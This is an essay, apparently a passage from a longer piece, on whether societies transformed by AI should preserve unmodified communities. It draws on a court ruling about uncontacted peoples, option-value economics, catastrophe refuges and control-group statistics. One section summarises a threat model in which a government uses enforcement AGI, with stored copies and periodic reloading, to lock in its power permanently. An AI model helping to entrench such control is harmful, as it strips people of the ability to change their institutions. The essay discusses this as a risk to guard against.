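Governments normally have to consult Indigenous peoples before approving projects on their land, but consulting people in isolation would end the isolation they are trying to keep. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights addressed this problem in *Caso Pueblos Indígenas Tagaeri y Taromenane vs. Ecuador* (2024), its first case on the rights of peoples in isolation. The Court decided the case on 4 September 2024 and notified Ecuador of the ruling in March 2025.

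The Court held that a state cannot consult uncontacted peoples in the usual way and must infer their wishes from what they do. If they avoid outsiders, respecting their consent means respecting that decision. States must also take precautions before approving oil projects or other activities, even when it is not scientifically certain that these would cause harm. Contact itself counts as serious or irreversible harm that states must prevent. The Ecuadorian lawyer Juan Auz (2025), in *The Justiciability of the Precautionary Principle*, calls the ruling a landmark.

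The Court lets a state permit entry into protected territory if its law clearly defines the exceptions and they either improve the protection of the people there or respond to an exceptional emergency. The judges also said that respecting people's isolation does not mean abandoning them to their fate. They acknowledged that the duties to respect isolation and to help are hard to combine, since an official who may not enter a territory can't treat an illness there.

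Refusals of contact can be easy to recognise. Some isolated peoples leave crossed spears on hunting paths, and the Sentinelese fire arrows at boats. It is harder to tell when people want contact. The Sentinelese sometimes accepted coconuts from Indian officials and then shot at boats that came too close, so accepting gifts evidently didn't mean they wanted the officials to land.

An encounter in Brazil in November 2026 raised the same difficulty. ABC News' *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous people in Brazil raises concerns over safety* (2026) reports that about 20 isolated Awá approached a government post and a Guajajara village in Maranhão state. They apparently asked a government team for yams and took the food back into the forest. The Ministry of Indigenous Peoples sent FUNAI staff and health workers to the area, but cautioned that a brief encounter does not mean a group has given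 up its isolation.

*Uncontacted Indigenous tribe makes a rare request for food* (Rao, 2026) reports that the Awá probably asked for food because their Amazon habitat was being destroyed. If so, Survival would call the contact forced, since it uses that word whenever outsiders have left people with no workable alternative, even if those people make the first approach. But the Awá may just have wanted yams. The ministry's caution seems right for now, because its staff can still respond if the Awá come back, whereas pursuing them into the forest could start an epidemic.

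Inferring consent from behaviour also treats a whole group as if it had one opinion. If a young Sentinelese woman wanted to leave, nobody outside would know. The Ecuador case shows how little can be done for individuals once contact has happened. In March 2013, members of the Taromenane speared a couple from the Waorani, a related people already in contact with outsiders. Relatives of the couple attacked the Taromenane 25 days later, killed between 30 and 50 of them and took away two sisters, aged about six and two. The Court found that the girls could not be returned, because that would have endangered them and the group. It also held that Ecuador had violated the girls' rights by letting them be separated and placed with families linked to their captors, and by making decisions about their lives without listening to them.

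Residents of a valley without AI could say what they wanted, so outsiders would have much less excuse for guessing. But if their grandchildren grew up knowing little about life outside, they could not give informed consent to staying unless someone described what they were missing, and that description might change the community.

### Protection on paper

Ecuador had protected the Tagaeri and Taromenane by law long before the Court ruled against it. In 1999, the government created a zone where it permanently banned all resource extraction. The decree allowed 20 days for setting the boundaries, but the government didn't finish until 2007, when it added a buffer ten kilometres wide. In 2019, Ecuador enlarged the zone to 8,185 square kilometres.

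The Court accepted that the zone and its buffer could be an effective safeguard. It faulted Ecuador for working slowly on the boundaries, approving oil development without considering reported sightings of isolated people, and failing to keep out illegal loggers. It also found that Ecuador knew of the danger before the 2013 attack and failed to prevent the attack.

Oil was the main obstacle to protection. In 2007, Ecuador offered to leave the oil under part of Yasuní National Park untouched if other countries contributed money. Few did, and in 2013 the government abandoned the plan and authorised drilling. This is a discouraging precedent for supporters of paying to preserve a reference point. Many people abroad thought the forest and its inhabitants were worth protecting, but their governments did not pay enough for Ecuador to give up the oil.

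In August 2023, almost 59 percent of voters in Ecuador chose to leave the oil in Block 43, one of the park's oil fields, in the ground indefinitely. Ecuador's Constitutional Court had already set a deadline of 31 August 2024 for closing the wells if the vote went that way. The Inter-American Court ordered Ecuador to carry out the result by March 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Ecuador officials ignore rainforest protection referendum* (2025).

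Ecuador missed both deadlines. Juan Bay, president of the Waorani Nation, said in Mongabay's *Ecuador failing to end Yasuní oil drilling* (2026) that the government had closed 10 of the block's 247 wells. Human Rights Watch found that the government claimed only five closures in 2024. Silva (2026) reports in *Fuse Failure Shuts 161 Ecuador Oil Wells at Referendum-Hit ITT Block* that a blown fuse triggered emergency shutdowns at 161 wells in September 2026 and reduced output by about 25,000 barrels. The block was evidently still producing six months after the later deadline.

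Bay said the government had promised to dismantle the block over five years, while the Waorani insisted on one year. Patricia Gualinga, an Indigenous leader, told Mongabay that officials use the country's crisis and organised crime to justify continued drilling. Protection that gives way whenever the state needs money does little for people who can't survive a lapse, though those problems are real and oil money would help with them. Bay also said the oil industry had divided Waorani communities by promising jobs, health care and schools that never came.

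A stricter judgment might have helped a little. Critics quoted in EcoAméricas' *Court finds Ecuador violated rights of isolated tribes* had hoped the Court would order a larger protected zone, since the Tagaeri and Taromenane range beyond the current one, but the Court left that decision to a technical commission. Ecuador hasn't carried out the closure the Court ordered, so it might well have ignored a larger zone too.

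In Peru, protection has stalled even earlier, before some reserves exist. In September 2025, a government commission voted eight to five against creating the Yavari-Mirim reserve, about 1.2 million hectares on the Brazilian border, which Indigenous organisations had sought for more than 20 years. The reserve would have covered part of a region that Survival says has more uncontacted groups than any other, about 26 counting both sides of the border. In November 2026, the government also blocked a proposal to protect Mashco Piro territory, according to *Peruvian government blocks proposal to protect uncontacted Indigenous people's territory* (Heath, 2026). Loggers work near the Mashco Piro, and clashes have killed people on both sides.

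The Inter-American Court held a hearing on 24 and 25 September 2026 on whether Peru had violated the rights of the Mashco Piro, Yora and Amahuaca, according to Mongabay's *Peru faces hearing over threats to uncontacted Indigenous groups in the Amazon* (2026). A ruling against Peru would give campaigners a stronger legal claim, but Ecuador's record suggests it would not be enough to keep loggers out. A community that refused AI would be vulnerable in the same way if its land became valuable and its protection depended on a government that wanted to use that land.

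## Do unmodified communities keep open a path that would otherwise close?

Brazil and India keep outsiders away from isolated peoples mainly for the sake of those peoples. A transformed society could have a more selfish reason to protect a valley where people live without AI, because it might one day want to return to that way of life. In the 1970s, economists thinking about forests worked out how to value keeping such an option open.

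### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop wild land when the development is irreversible and people will later know more about what the land was worth. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a similar problem, using the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Both papers concluded that planners take irreversible steps too often when they use the usual cost-benefit method, which replaces each uncertain benefit with its average.

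The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a government that can clear a forest for farmland now, or keep it and decide later. The government knows what the farmland would earn but not whether the forest contains valuable genetic information. Keeping the forest for good yields a total benefit of 320 if the information proves valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for now and clearing it later yields 140 either way.

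Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely, clearing the forest at once is worth 200, and keeping it for good is worth 190 on average. The usual method then favours clearing. But a government that waits can keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if it doesn't. That yields 320 half the time and 140 the other half, or 230 on average. Waiting is worth 30 more than clearing at once, and that difference is the option value of not clearing yet.

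Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general form. Let K and C be the benefits of keeping and of clearing, and let E stand for the average over everything the government might learn. Then:

option value = E[max(K, C)] − max(E[K], E[C])

The result can't be negative, because picking the better course in each case does at least as well on average as choosing one course in advance. For the forest, the result is 40 rather than 30, because Fisher compares waiting and learning to keeping the forest without learning anything.

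People buy fire insurance, by contrast, because they dislike risk, and the policy pays out whether or not they have learned anything. Fisher mentions an older concept, also called option value, that also depends on dislike of risk. Arrow and Fisher's option value exists even for people who don't mind risk, but only if they will learn something while they can still act on it. If a society could never discover that its transformation was a mistake, the valley would have no option value, though it might still be insurance against a sudden disaster.

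Waiting can also do irreversible harm. In the OECD chapter's example, a government that delays climate policy avoids spending money it can't recover but allows warming it can't reverse. If a whole country put off AI medicine until it knew more, some patients would die who could have been saved. Keeping one valley unmodified avoids most of this harm, because everyone else goes ahead.

The theory is less helpful on how much to preserve. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions change when planners can develop part of the land instead of all or none. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found that expecting to learn more justifies earlier precaution only under quite restrictive assumptions about people's attitudes to risk. Estimates of option value also vary. A study of Costa Rican forests described by the OECD found that option value justified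 some extra conservation but mattered much less than estimating the ordinary values correctly. So planners should include option value in the calculation but can't assume it will decide the matter.

### Which changes could people undo?

The argument for the valley depends on enhancements being easier to adopt later than to reverse. Someone without an implant can usually get one later, but someone who has lived with one for thirty years may not be able to return to how they were. Enhancements that work only on embryos are an exception, since an adult can no longer get them, though that adult's children still could.

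Some parts of a transformation are easier to reverse than others. A person who asks a chatbot about every decision can stop tomorrow, although the first few decisions may go badly. Surgeons could perhaps remove an implant, but the brain may have adapted to it.

A germline change, meaning an alteration to eggs, sperm or embryos that later generations inherit, is probably permanent for the person born with it. But later parents could restore the original sequence in their own children if somebody had kept a copy and the technology still worked. A population could therefore reverse a change that none of its living members could reverse in themselves. The OECD chapter makes a similar point about forests, which can grow back after farmers clear them and look much the same, though with a different ecology.

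Skills disappear more gradually. If every midwife in a country relies on an AI system to spot a dangerous birth, the ability to spot one unaided lasts until the last midwife who trained without AI retires. Others could relearn it from books and from their own mistakes, but those mistakes would kill mothers and babies. A valley where midwives still worked without AI could make the period of relearning much shorter.

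Institutions may be the hardest to change back. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that events this century could fix features of society for an extremely long time. The essay uses a definition of "lock-in" from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature is locked in at some moment if people were quite unsure before then how it would turn out in the long run, and much less unsure afterwards. A feature can be locked in even if the people in charge are able to change it, because they may never want to.

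MacAskill describes how a dominant government could do this with AGI. It would train a system to enforce a constitution, give that system control over the police and army, and store copies in several places in case somebody destroyed one. Later systems would learn and change, so the government would reload the original from time to time to check that they still followed the constitution, much as if Americans today could ask James Madison what theirs meant.

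Rulers might gain permanent power without planning for it from the start. A government sure of power for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, then use those twenty to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He also expects that people will be able to choose the preferences of AI systems and eventually of their own children. If a regime's citizens had been designed to approve of it, the regime would not need to watch them.

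The valley offers little protection against any of this. Its residents could teach outsiders to farm, but they couldn't make an AI-run police force stand down, and a government that regarded them as a threat could remove them. The option to return can therefore be lost while the valley is still thriving. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state of society in which many futures remain open and people make major decisions thoughtfully. A valley could be a small part of that, but the surrounding society would still need institutions it could change.

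MacAskill's argument depends on how powerful AI becomes and who controls it, and he says he isn't confident that these events will happen. But if there is even a modest chance of lock-in, the valley would be useful only if it existed, and others listened to its residents, before institutions became hard to change.

### A worked example

A simple formula shows what has to be true for the valley to be worth keeping as a way back:

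V = p·d·u·(R − M) − c

Here p is the chance that the transformation is a mistake, d is the chance that people detect the mistake if there is one, and u is the chance that the community survives and can act once they have detected it. The value of d depends partly on how well a comparison with the valley reveals errors. R is the value of the path people recover, M is the value of the mistaken one, and c is the cost of keeping the community.

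The numbers below are illustrative, on a scale where a transformation that goes well is worth 100. If p = 0.2, d = 0.5, u = 0.6, R = 70 and M = 20, the community has a 6 percent chance of making possible a recovery worth 50, so the gross gain is 3. The table varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Calculation | Gain before cost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 50 | 3.0 |
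| The mistake always destroys the community | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0 × 50 | 0 |
| Severe mistakes usually destroy it, mild ones never do | 0.2 × 0.5 × 22 | 2.2 |
| Society would often have recovered anyway | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 50 | 1.0 |
| One good transformation in ten causes a false alarm | 3 − 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 30 | 1.6 |
| One good transformation in five causes a false alarm | 3 − 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 30 | 0.1 |

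Anyone who estimates u and R − M separately will overrate the community if it is least likely to survive the worst disasters. Suppose half of all mistakes are mild and leave 30 to recover, while the other half are severe and leave 70, so the average is still 50. Suppose also that the valley always survives the mild mistakes but survives only one in five of the severe ones, so its average chance of surviving is still 0.6. The expected recovery is then half of 30 plus half of 14 (a fifth of 70), which is 22, whereas multiplying the two averages gives 30.

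People also tend to credit the valley with recoveries that would have happened without it. If the surrounding society could have recovered on its own in two thirds of the cases where the valley helps, the valley contributes only 0.2 to u, and the gain falls to 1.

A false alarm occurs when the transformation is going well but people conclude from the valley that it isn't and turn back, losing the difference between 100 and 70. At a false alarm rate of one in five, almost none of the gain is left. This may underestimate the valley's value, because the same asymmetry that makes it useful also makes false alarms less harmful. People who wrongly gave up AI could take it up again, so they might lose twenty years of its benefits instead of all of them, though patients who died in those years would never get those benefits.

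The downside looks small by comparison. A gain of 3 is 3 percent of the value of a good transformed future, while in a country of fifty million, a valley of five thousand is one person in ten thousand. Even if the chances multiplied to one in a thousand, the gain would be 0.05, or one part in two thousand of the value of the whole society. Supporters might conclude that almost any chance of being useful justifies keeping the valley.

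That conclusion is premature, because the same arithmetic favours nearly every precaution with a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a civilisation. The case for unmodified communities depends on how they compare with other ways of spending the money, including ways that don't require anyone to live without modern medicine.

### Refuges after a catastrophe

If a war or pandemic killed most people, the valley might be useful as a refuge from which survivors could rebuild. It would not be needed as a control group, because people would notice the disaster without one.

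The economist Robin Hanson made a similar proposal in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007). He argued that much of the danger comes after the initial disaster, when systems that rely on one another fail together. A city without electricity soon has no clean water, and a judge whose family is hungry may take a bribe. If only about a hundred people were left, they could not run a factory or perhaps even a farm. Hanson therefore suggested populating refuges with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, who would bring their tools. They could take turns in the refuge and otherwise live simply in a protected region, which would keep their skills fresh.

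The protected region is much like the valley, so Hanson's refuge would need a living community to draw on. Two scholars later accused him of proposing to imprison and enslave people of colour. In *Bizarre Accusations*, Hanson answers that he meant to hire people and pay them enough to gain their consent. Their wages would be part of c.

Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, is more doubtful about their value. A refuge helps only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover in ways other survivors couldn't. Most of the disasters Beckstead considers don't meet all of these conditions. A hostile AI could probably find and kill the people in the refuge too. An earthquake would leave so many survivors elsewhere that nobody would need the refuge. After severe climate change, people leaving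 the refuge would face the same damaged environment as everybody else. Only an engineered pandemic or a nuclear weapon built to spread long-lasting radioactive cobalt could plausibly leave people in a refuge as the sole survivors, and Beckstead doubts either would.

The more promising cases are a worldwide food shortage and a collapse of social order. A refuge would add little to the world's remaining food or skills, but it might contain an already organised group that had both. This also seems to be the best argument for the valley, whose farmers, doctor and teachers would know one another and be used to making decisions together, while survivors in a city might first have to work out whom to trust.

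The speed of the collapse would then matter a great deal. Suppose the valley has 300 experienced farmers, each of whom can train ten people every two years, and everyone they train does the same. After two years there are 3,300 farmers, and after eight years more than four million. That would be fast enough if the surrounding society were giving up automated farming gradually. If the machines stopped in spring and food ran out by winter, the valley could feed itself and some neighbours at most.

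Beckstead also points out that the world already has refuges of a sort, including government bunkers, submarine crews and isolated peoples. Isolated peoples know how to live without modern infrastructure, and a single catastrophe would struggle to reach them all. But Beckstead thinks they might be less likely than others to rebuild an industrial civilisation, which depended on particular scientific and commercial habits. They could keep humanity going but not recover the path that a transformed society had left. The Amish come closer to that path because they know both horse-drawn farming and metalworking, though they would lose the customers and hospitals they now rely on.

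A purpose-built refuge would protect people better than the valley could. In *Existential Risks* (2014), the philosopher Karim Jebari sketches an underground shelter for about 150 people. The state would draft them as it drafts jurors, quarantine them for at least a few weeks, and replace them every year or so. They would have supplies for decades, a small nuclear reactor for power, and tanks for growing food under artificial light. Somebody would always be inside, so the shelter would work even against a germ that spreads for weeks before anyone feels ill.

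Jebari compares the shelter's cost to that of an American Ohio-class submarine, which carries 155 people and costs about $2 billion. Even at ten times that price, the shelter would be far cheaper than a colony on the Moon. *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017) proposes using nuclear submarines themselves as shelters. Confinement would be hard on the crew in either case. Jebari notes that people in Biosphere 2, an experiment in living inside a sealed dome in Arizona, became depressed and split into factions while short of food and oxygen.

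According to *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015), a successful refuge must be isolated from the catastrophe and able to support itself. The valley would struggle to meet either condition. Its residents breathe the same air as everyone else, sell crops to outsiders and sometimes travel to the city. Jebari's crew would have a much better chance of surviving a pandemic.

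But Jebari's crew would be of little use after a mistake that took fifty years to notice. If a state drafted 150 adults at random from a transformed society, it would get 150 people with implants who had never made a medical decision without AI, and they would leave the shelter just as modified as they entered it. Beckstead leaves slow cultural change out of his analysis because refuges would do little about it, but the valley seems most useful for mistakes of that kind. A government worried about slow cultural change as well as deadly catastrophes would need both the valley and a bunker, since a bunker would protect people's lives but not preserve their way of living.

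Jebari's discussion of engineering gives some support for keeping more than one such community. Engineers who don't know how a bridge might fail build it to carry far more than the expected load. Jebari thinks human diversity may protect humanity in a similar way, though nobody can predict which differences will matter. If so, ten small communities that refuse different things would be safer than one large one. Amish districts already resemble this a little, since their rules differ.

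### Would an archive do the job?

Keeping an archive is much cheaper than supporting a community. A government could store seeds, genomes, manuals and thousands of hours of film of midwives and farmers at work, with copies on several continents. An archive also doesn't depend on young people staying in their community or on anyone turning down a cancer drug.

An archive is probably a better way to preserve genes than a living community. A stored genome would preserve the original sequence as reliably as a living person could, and both Hanson and Jebari suggest storing genetic material so that a small group could recover its diversity. Jebari would freeze fertilised eggs, which adds little to the cost. A child born from one of these eggs in a transformed society would be unmodified only in body, because the parents would have implants and the school would rely on AI advice.

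Hanson doubts that books would help much with skills. He thinks tools, skills and institutions are useful only when they fit together, and gives the example of a fence, which is valuable on a prairie but useless in a jungle. A manual for a 2020 tractor doesn't help people who have no fuel or spare parts. The valley's farmers have animals, seed and tools that work together, and neighbours who can mend a plough.

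Hanson, though, was thinking of a hundred people after a near-extinction. A society that gradually decided AI had been a mistake would still have millions of literate people, working factories and several decades. Good manuals and films might be nearly enough for them. They would probably have plenty of hobbyists who baked, sewed or grew vegetables by hand. If a particular skill mattered, such as surgery, the government could pay a few hundred surgeons to keep operating without AI, which would be easier than preserving a whole valley to keep its doctor's skills.

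AI could make archives even more useful. The government in Forethought's example keeps an old AI system to reload and ask what the founders intended. A society could do the same with a system trained only on records from before the transformation, and ask it how people used to settle a boundary dispute or treat a fever. But if the mistake was relying on AI for judgement, people would be relying on AI again to correct it. They would also have to trust that nobody had altered the old system.

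A living community has an advantage over records when its members have never written down what they do. A researcher could record an Amish bishop reciting the Ordnung, but the recording would not show how a district persuades a stubborn member to give up a phone. The Matis lost their shamans after contact with outsiders. Recordings might have saved the shamans' songs, but perhaps not the training that made someone a shaman.

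Farming methods also have to change as local conditions change. By 2130, a manual from 2030 might describe crops, pests and rainfall patterns no longer found in that valley, while the farmers there would have adjusted a little every year. To keep an archive up to date, somebody would have to test methods in a field.

People who want to leave the transformed society could also move to the valley without waiting for the majority to decide. A woman in the city who regrets her dependence on AI could move there next month, if the residents would have her, and learn to live without it among people who already do. With only an archive, she could read how to live without AI, but she would have to find others to live that way with her.

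A government could test how much of this an archive could replace. Hanson suggests testing refuges by isolating real people near them for long periods, and the same test would work here. A few hundred volunteers could try to live for five years using only the archive, keeping a list of everything they had to ask people in the valley.

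## Could an unmodified community work as a control group?

An archive can show how people lived before a transformation, but not how they would be living now if it hadn't happened. To find out how thirty years of AI advice affected loneliness, for example, researchers need people who lived through the same years without that advice.

MercatorNet's opinion piece *Most countercultural of all* says the Amish have "unwittingly become a control group" for many recent social ills. But the Amish also differ from their neighbours in religion, schooling, family size and work. If Amish teenagers turned out to be less anxious than others, any of these differences could be the reason.

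### What makes a comparison fair?

Nobody can observe the same person both with and without AI advice over the same thirty years, so researchers use a control group to estimate how people who had the advice would have fared without it. The control group's members have to resemble those people in whatever else affects the outcome, and they have to go without the advice throughout. Researchers also have to measure both groups in the same way.

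If the groups don't match, the comparison mixes two things:

observed difference = effect of AI + difference that would have existed anyway

Suppose surveys find that 30 percent of people in the city and 20 percent in the valley are lonely. If 26 percent of city people would have been lonely even without AI, because they move house more often, then AI accounts for only four points of the ten-point difference. But nobody can measure that 26 percent. Researchers who assign a treatment by lottery don't need that figure, because random assignment makes the two groups alike on average.

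A society that changes all at once has no unchanged group left for comparison. *Treatment Effects in Staggered Adoption Designs with Non-Parallel Trends* (2023) points out that once every person, town or country being studied has received a treatment, methods that rely on a comparison group can't recover its effects in later periods. Data from earlier years would still show the quick effects of AI advice, but a harm that took thirty years to appear would emerge after the comparison group was gone.

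Something close to this happened with lead. In *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, Needleman (1998) describes how Kehoe, who became medical director of the company behind leaded petrol, looked for people who hadn't been exposed to lead. He began with workers who didn't handle the additive but worked in a plant that made it. They had lead in their blood, and Kehoe concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body. When critics objected that the plant had contaminated these workers, he went to a village outside Mexico City and found lead in the villagers too, but they cooked in and ate from pottery that contained it.

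The geochemist Clair Patterson found cleaner comparisons in mummies from before the Iron Age, tuna from deep water and old Greenland ice. He showed that modern people carried about 100 times as much lead as their ancestors had before industry. Patterson didn't need a living community, because lead stays in a body for thousands of years. A study of whether AI advice affects loneliness would need living people, because loneliness leaves no such trace, and the valley might be a less clean comparison, like the Mexican village.

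### Asthma among Amish and Hutterite children

A study of asthma in Amish and Hutterite children shows how much a well-matched comparison can reveal. Both groups are Christian farming peoples whose ancestors left Europe for America, but the Hutterites live on large communal farms with modern machinery. Earlier surveys had found asthma in 5.2 percent of Amish schoolchildren and 21.3 percent of Hutterite schoolchildren. The rates of allergic sensitisation, an immune reaction to common allergens, were 7.2 and 33.3 percent respectively.

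In *Innate Immunity and Asthma Risk in Amish and Hutterite Farm Children* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2016), Stein, Hrusch and colleagues tried to explain the gap. In late 2012 they examined 30 Amish children in Indiana and 30 Hutterite children in South Dakota, matched by sex and by age to within a year. None of the Amish children had asthma, while six of the Hutterites did.

The researchers took blood, compared the children's ancestry using tens of thousands of genetic variants, and left dust collectors in ten homes from each group for a month. The two groups were genetically very similar, but the median level of endotoxin, a substance from the outer walls of some bacteria, was 6.8 times as high in dust from the Amish homes. The Amish children's white blood cells showed signs of long exposure to microbes, and they reacted less strongly than the Hutterite children's when the team exposed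 them to bacterial material in the laboratory.

This still left open whether the dust was the cause, so the team tested it on mice. They made the mice allergic to an egg-white protein and put dust extract into their noses every two or three days for several weeks. When the mice were exposed to the protein again, Amish dust significantly reduced the asthma-like reaction, while Hutterite dust made the airways more reactive. Amish dust gave no protection to mice that lacked two proteins needed by the innate immune system, the body's general first response to microbes. This suggested that the dust protects by acting through the innate immune system.

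The comparison worked because so much else was alike. Both peoples have large families, vaccinate most of their children, breastfeed for a long time, eat similar food, avoid tobacco smoke and keep no pets indoors. The large difference is in how they farm. Amish families live on small dairy farms and work the fields with horses. *Harnessing the Farm Effect* (Hollinger, Grayson and colleagues, 2025) adds that the whole Amish family often helps with the chores, while Hutterite farms are often some distance from the houses and only men and older boys work on them.

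Asthma also suits this kind of study. Dust from a cowshed in Indiana doesn't reach a child in South Dakota, and parents in both places want their children to breathe easily. The Amish presumably didn't keep horses to prevent asthma, so families prone to asthma probably hadn't sorted themselves into one group.

The choice of comparison group affects how large the benefit looks. In the interview *Innate Immune Activation Protects Amish Children From Asthma*, the researchers put the average asthma rate for American children aged 5 to 14 at 10.3 percent. The Amish rate is half that average, and the Hutterite rate is about double it. Treating the Hutterites as representative of modern life in general would therefore exaggerate its harm.

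Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small, that they saw each child only once, and that their way of recruiting Hutterites favoured children with asthma. The immune differences remained when they left out children with asthma or allergies. A harder problem is that they compared only two communities, so any other difference between them could have contributed to the results. The mouse experiments help address this, as does evidence from elsewhere. Hollinger and colleagues describe a survey of rural families in Austria, Germany and Switzerland that found asthma in 1 percent of children exposed to stables and farm milk in infancy, against 12 percent of children exposed to neither. But other studies found no link between growing up on a farm and asthma itself.

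### Would the method carry over to AI and enhancement?

The closest equivalent would be to compare two similar valleys, one that took up AI and one that didn't. Comparing the valley with the whole country would repeat MercatorNet's mistake. But whatever led the two valleys to choose differently might also affect how their people fare. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that people who take up AI early tend to be more skilled or motivated than those who don't, which makes AI look more useful than it is.

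People can also skew the comparison later by leaving. Suppose 200 of the valley's 1,000 young adults are depressed. Half of them move to the city, as do a fifth of the others. The valley now has 100 depressed people out of 740, so its rate has fallen from 20 percent to under 14, although nobody has recovered. Researchers could avoid this by counting everyone according to where they were born. The valley's group would then include people who had left and were using AI, which would make AI's effects harder to detect, but their leaving would no longer lower the valley's rate.

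Leakage is harder to prevent with AI than with farm dust. The Amish man who reached ChatGPT on a flip phone had broken no rule, and a valley resident could unknowingly get AI advice from a cousin in the city. Curiosity also makes leakage more likely. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), an experiment on office-type tasks, 62 percent of those who had worked without the AI assistant wanted to see the version with it afterwards. Leakage usually makes the two groups look more alike, so a real harm or benefit of AI would seem smaller than it is.

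AI would also affect the valley even if nobody there used it. *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* (2018) sets out the usual assumption that one unit's treatment doesn't affect another. Trade breaks this assumption because automated farms could undercut the valley's crops. Its people might then become poor and anxious, which would make AI users look well off by comparison. The valley can therefore show how people fare without AI in a world full of it, which may be very different from how everyone would fare if nobody had it.

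Enhancements are in some ways less likely than ideas to spread into a control group, because people can't acquire an implant through conversation. An inherited genetic change could enter the community through marriage, but a test would detect it. A drug or implant that lifts mood raises a different problem, because it may also change how people answer survey questions about their happiness.

Even without altered moods, the two sides may disagree about what to measure. Both would count infant deaths. But if an implant shortened grief, people in the city might record fewer months of misery after a funeral, while people in the valley might think something had gone wrong with how the city loves its dead.

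Schools already face a milder version of this problem. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which some students could use AI while learning and others could not, and all of them took a test without it about a week later. This treats both groups alike, but an enthusiast could object that these students will have AI for the rest of their lives, so what matters is how well they do with it, while a sceptic would want to know what they can do alone. Reporting scores both with and without AI would be more honest than choosing one, though it wouldn't settle which matters more.

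AI may also change the standards by which people judge the results. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports changes that were still present about two weeks later. Only 47 people remained at the end of the experiment, and it doesn't show whether the changes would last thirty years. Still, it would be sensible for both sides to agree on which outcomes to measure before most people adopt a technology, and to keep asking the same questions afterwards.

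### How many people does a valley count for?

A valley of 10,000 sounds like a large sample. Its people, however, share a doctor, a school, the weather and many of their grandparents, so the ten-thousandth resident adds little that the others haven't already shown. Statisticians correct for this with:

effective n = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of people in a community, and ρ (rho) measures how alike they are in a given outcome. It is the share of the outcome's total variation that lies between communities rather than within them. If ρ is 0, each person counts as a separate observation. If ρ is 1, everyone in a community has the same outcome, so the whole community counts as one person.

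With ρ = 0.05, the denominator for a community of 10,000 is about 501, so the community counts as about 20 independent people. Making it larger barely helps, because this count can never exceed 1/ρ, or 20. Twenty communities of 500 also contain 10,000 people, but each counts as about 19, and together they count as about 385.

| Resemblance (ρ) | One community of 10,000 | Twenty communities of 500 |
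|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 909 | 6,671 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 1,669 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 385 |
| 0.288 | 3 | 69 |

The range in the table is realistic. Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, calculated ρ for 112 measures among patients at 73 American practices. The median was 0.0185, but values ranged from below 0.001 for some illnesses and aspects of quality of life to 0.288 for whether a patient had recently had a particular blood test. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives 0.01 to 0.10 as typical for teaching programmes and clinical sites. Unlike patients of one clinic, who may never meet, people in a valley marry each other and often believe the same things, so 0.05 could easily be too low for outcomes such as divorce or trust.

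If the true rate of loneliness in communities without AI were 20 percent, an estimate from one community of 10,000 would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, which is too wide to be much use for detecting a four-point effect. With twenty communities, the margin would be about four points, which would be barely enough.

A single community is a weaker control group than the formula implies, because researchers can't estimate ρ from it and would have to take a value from elsewhere. They also couldn't tell whether the valley's people were less lonely because they had no AI or because they had an unusually good minister.

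Many small communities are more informative than one large one, provided they are independent. If one charity founded twenty communities, wrote their rules and trained their teachers, they would resemble a single community. The Amish have some 2,600 churches, but these are not fully independent because they share a faith and a small number of ancestors. Small communities are also more fragile, and five hundred people can't support a hospital. A few communities could share one and still run their schools and courts separately, though this would make them somewhat less independent.

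### Who would act on the result?

A detected error gets corrected only if somebody looks at the figures, other people believe them, and someone who believes them has the power to act. If each of these has an 80 percent chance, all three happen about half the time.

Leaded petrol went wrong at each stage. Three health scientists predicted at a government meeting in 1925 that it would raise the amount of lead in people's bodies. Industry paid for nearly all research on lead over the next fifty years, and most of the money went to Kehoe. After Patterson challenged Kehoe and refused the lead industry's support, he lost his contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. Needleman plainly admires Patterson, but that doesn't change how long the delay was. Companies took two years to put lead into petrol, and removing it took sixty. The average lead level in American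 children's blood then fell from 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1978 to 3.6 by the late 1990s.

A transformed society could have the same problem with AI companies that pay for research or hold the data. If most people ask an AI system whether a study is sound, they would also be relying on AI to judge the valley's evidence against relying on AI. Independent funding would help, and so would a rule, set in advance, about which results oblige a government to hold a review.

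People who accept a finding and want to act on it may still not know how. Fernando Martinez, who worked on the Amish study, later led a trial of a bacterial extract that doctors hoped would imitate protective exposure to microbes. Smith's *Bacterial trial fails to demonstrate early asthma prevention* reports that 822 young children at high risk of asthma received either the extract or a placebo for two years. By age six, 21 percent of each group had asthma. The extract was not Amish dust, so the trial doesn't refute the earlier study, but doctors still can't prevent asthma by giving children what seems to protect the Amish. Similarly, a city that learned its people were lonelier than the valley's might not know which part of valley life to copy.

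### Do researchers need a permanent community?

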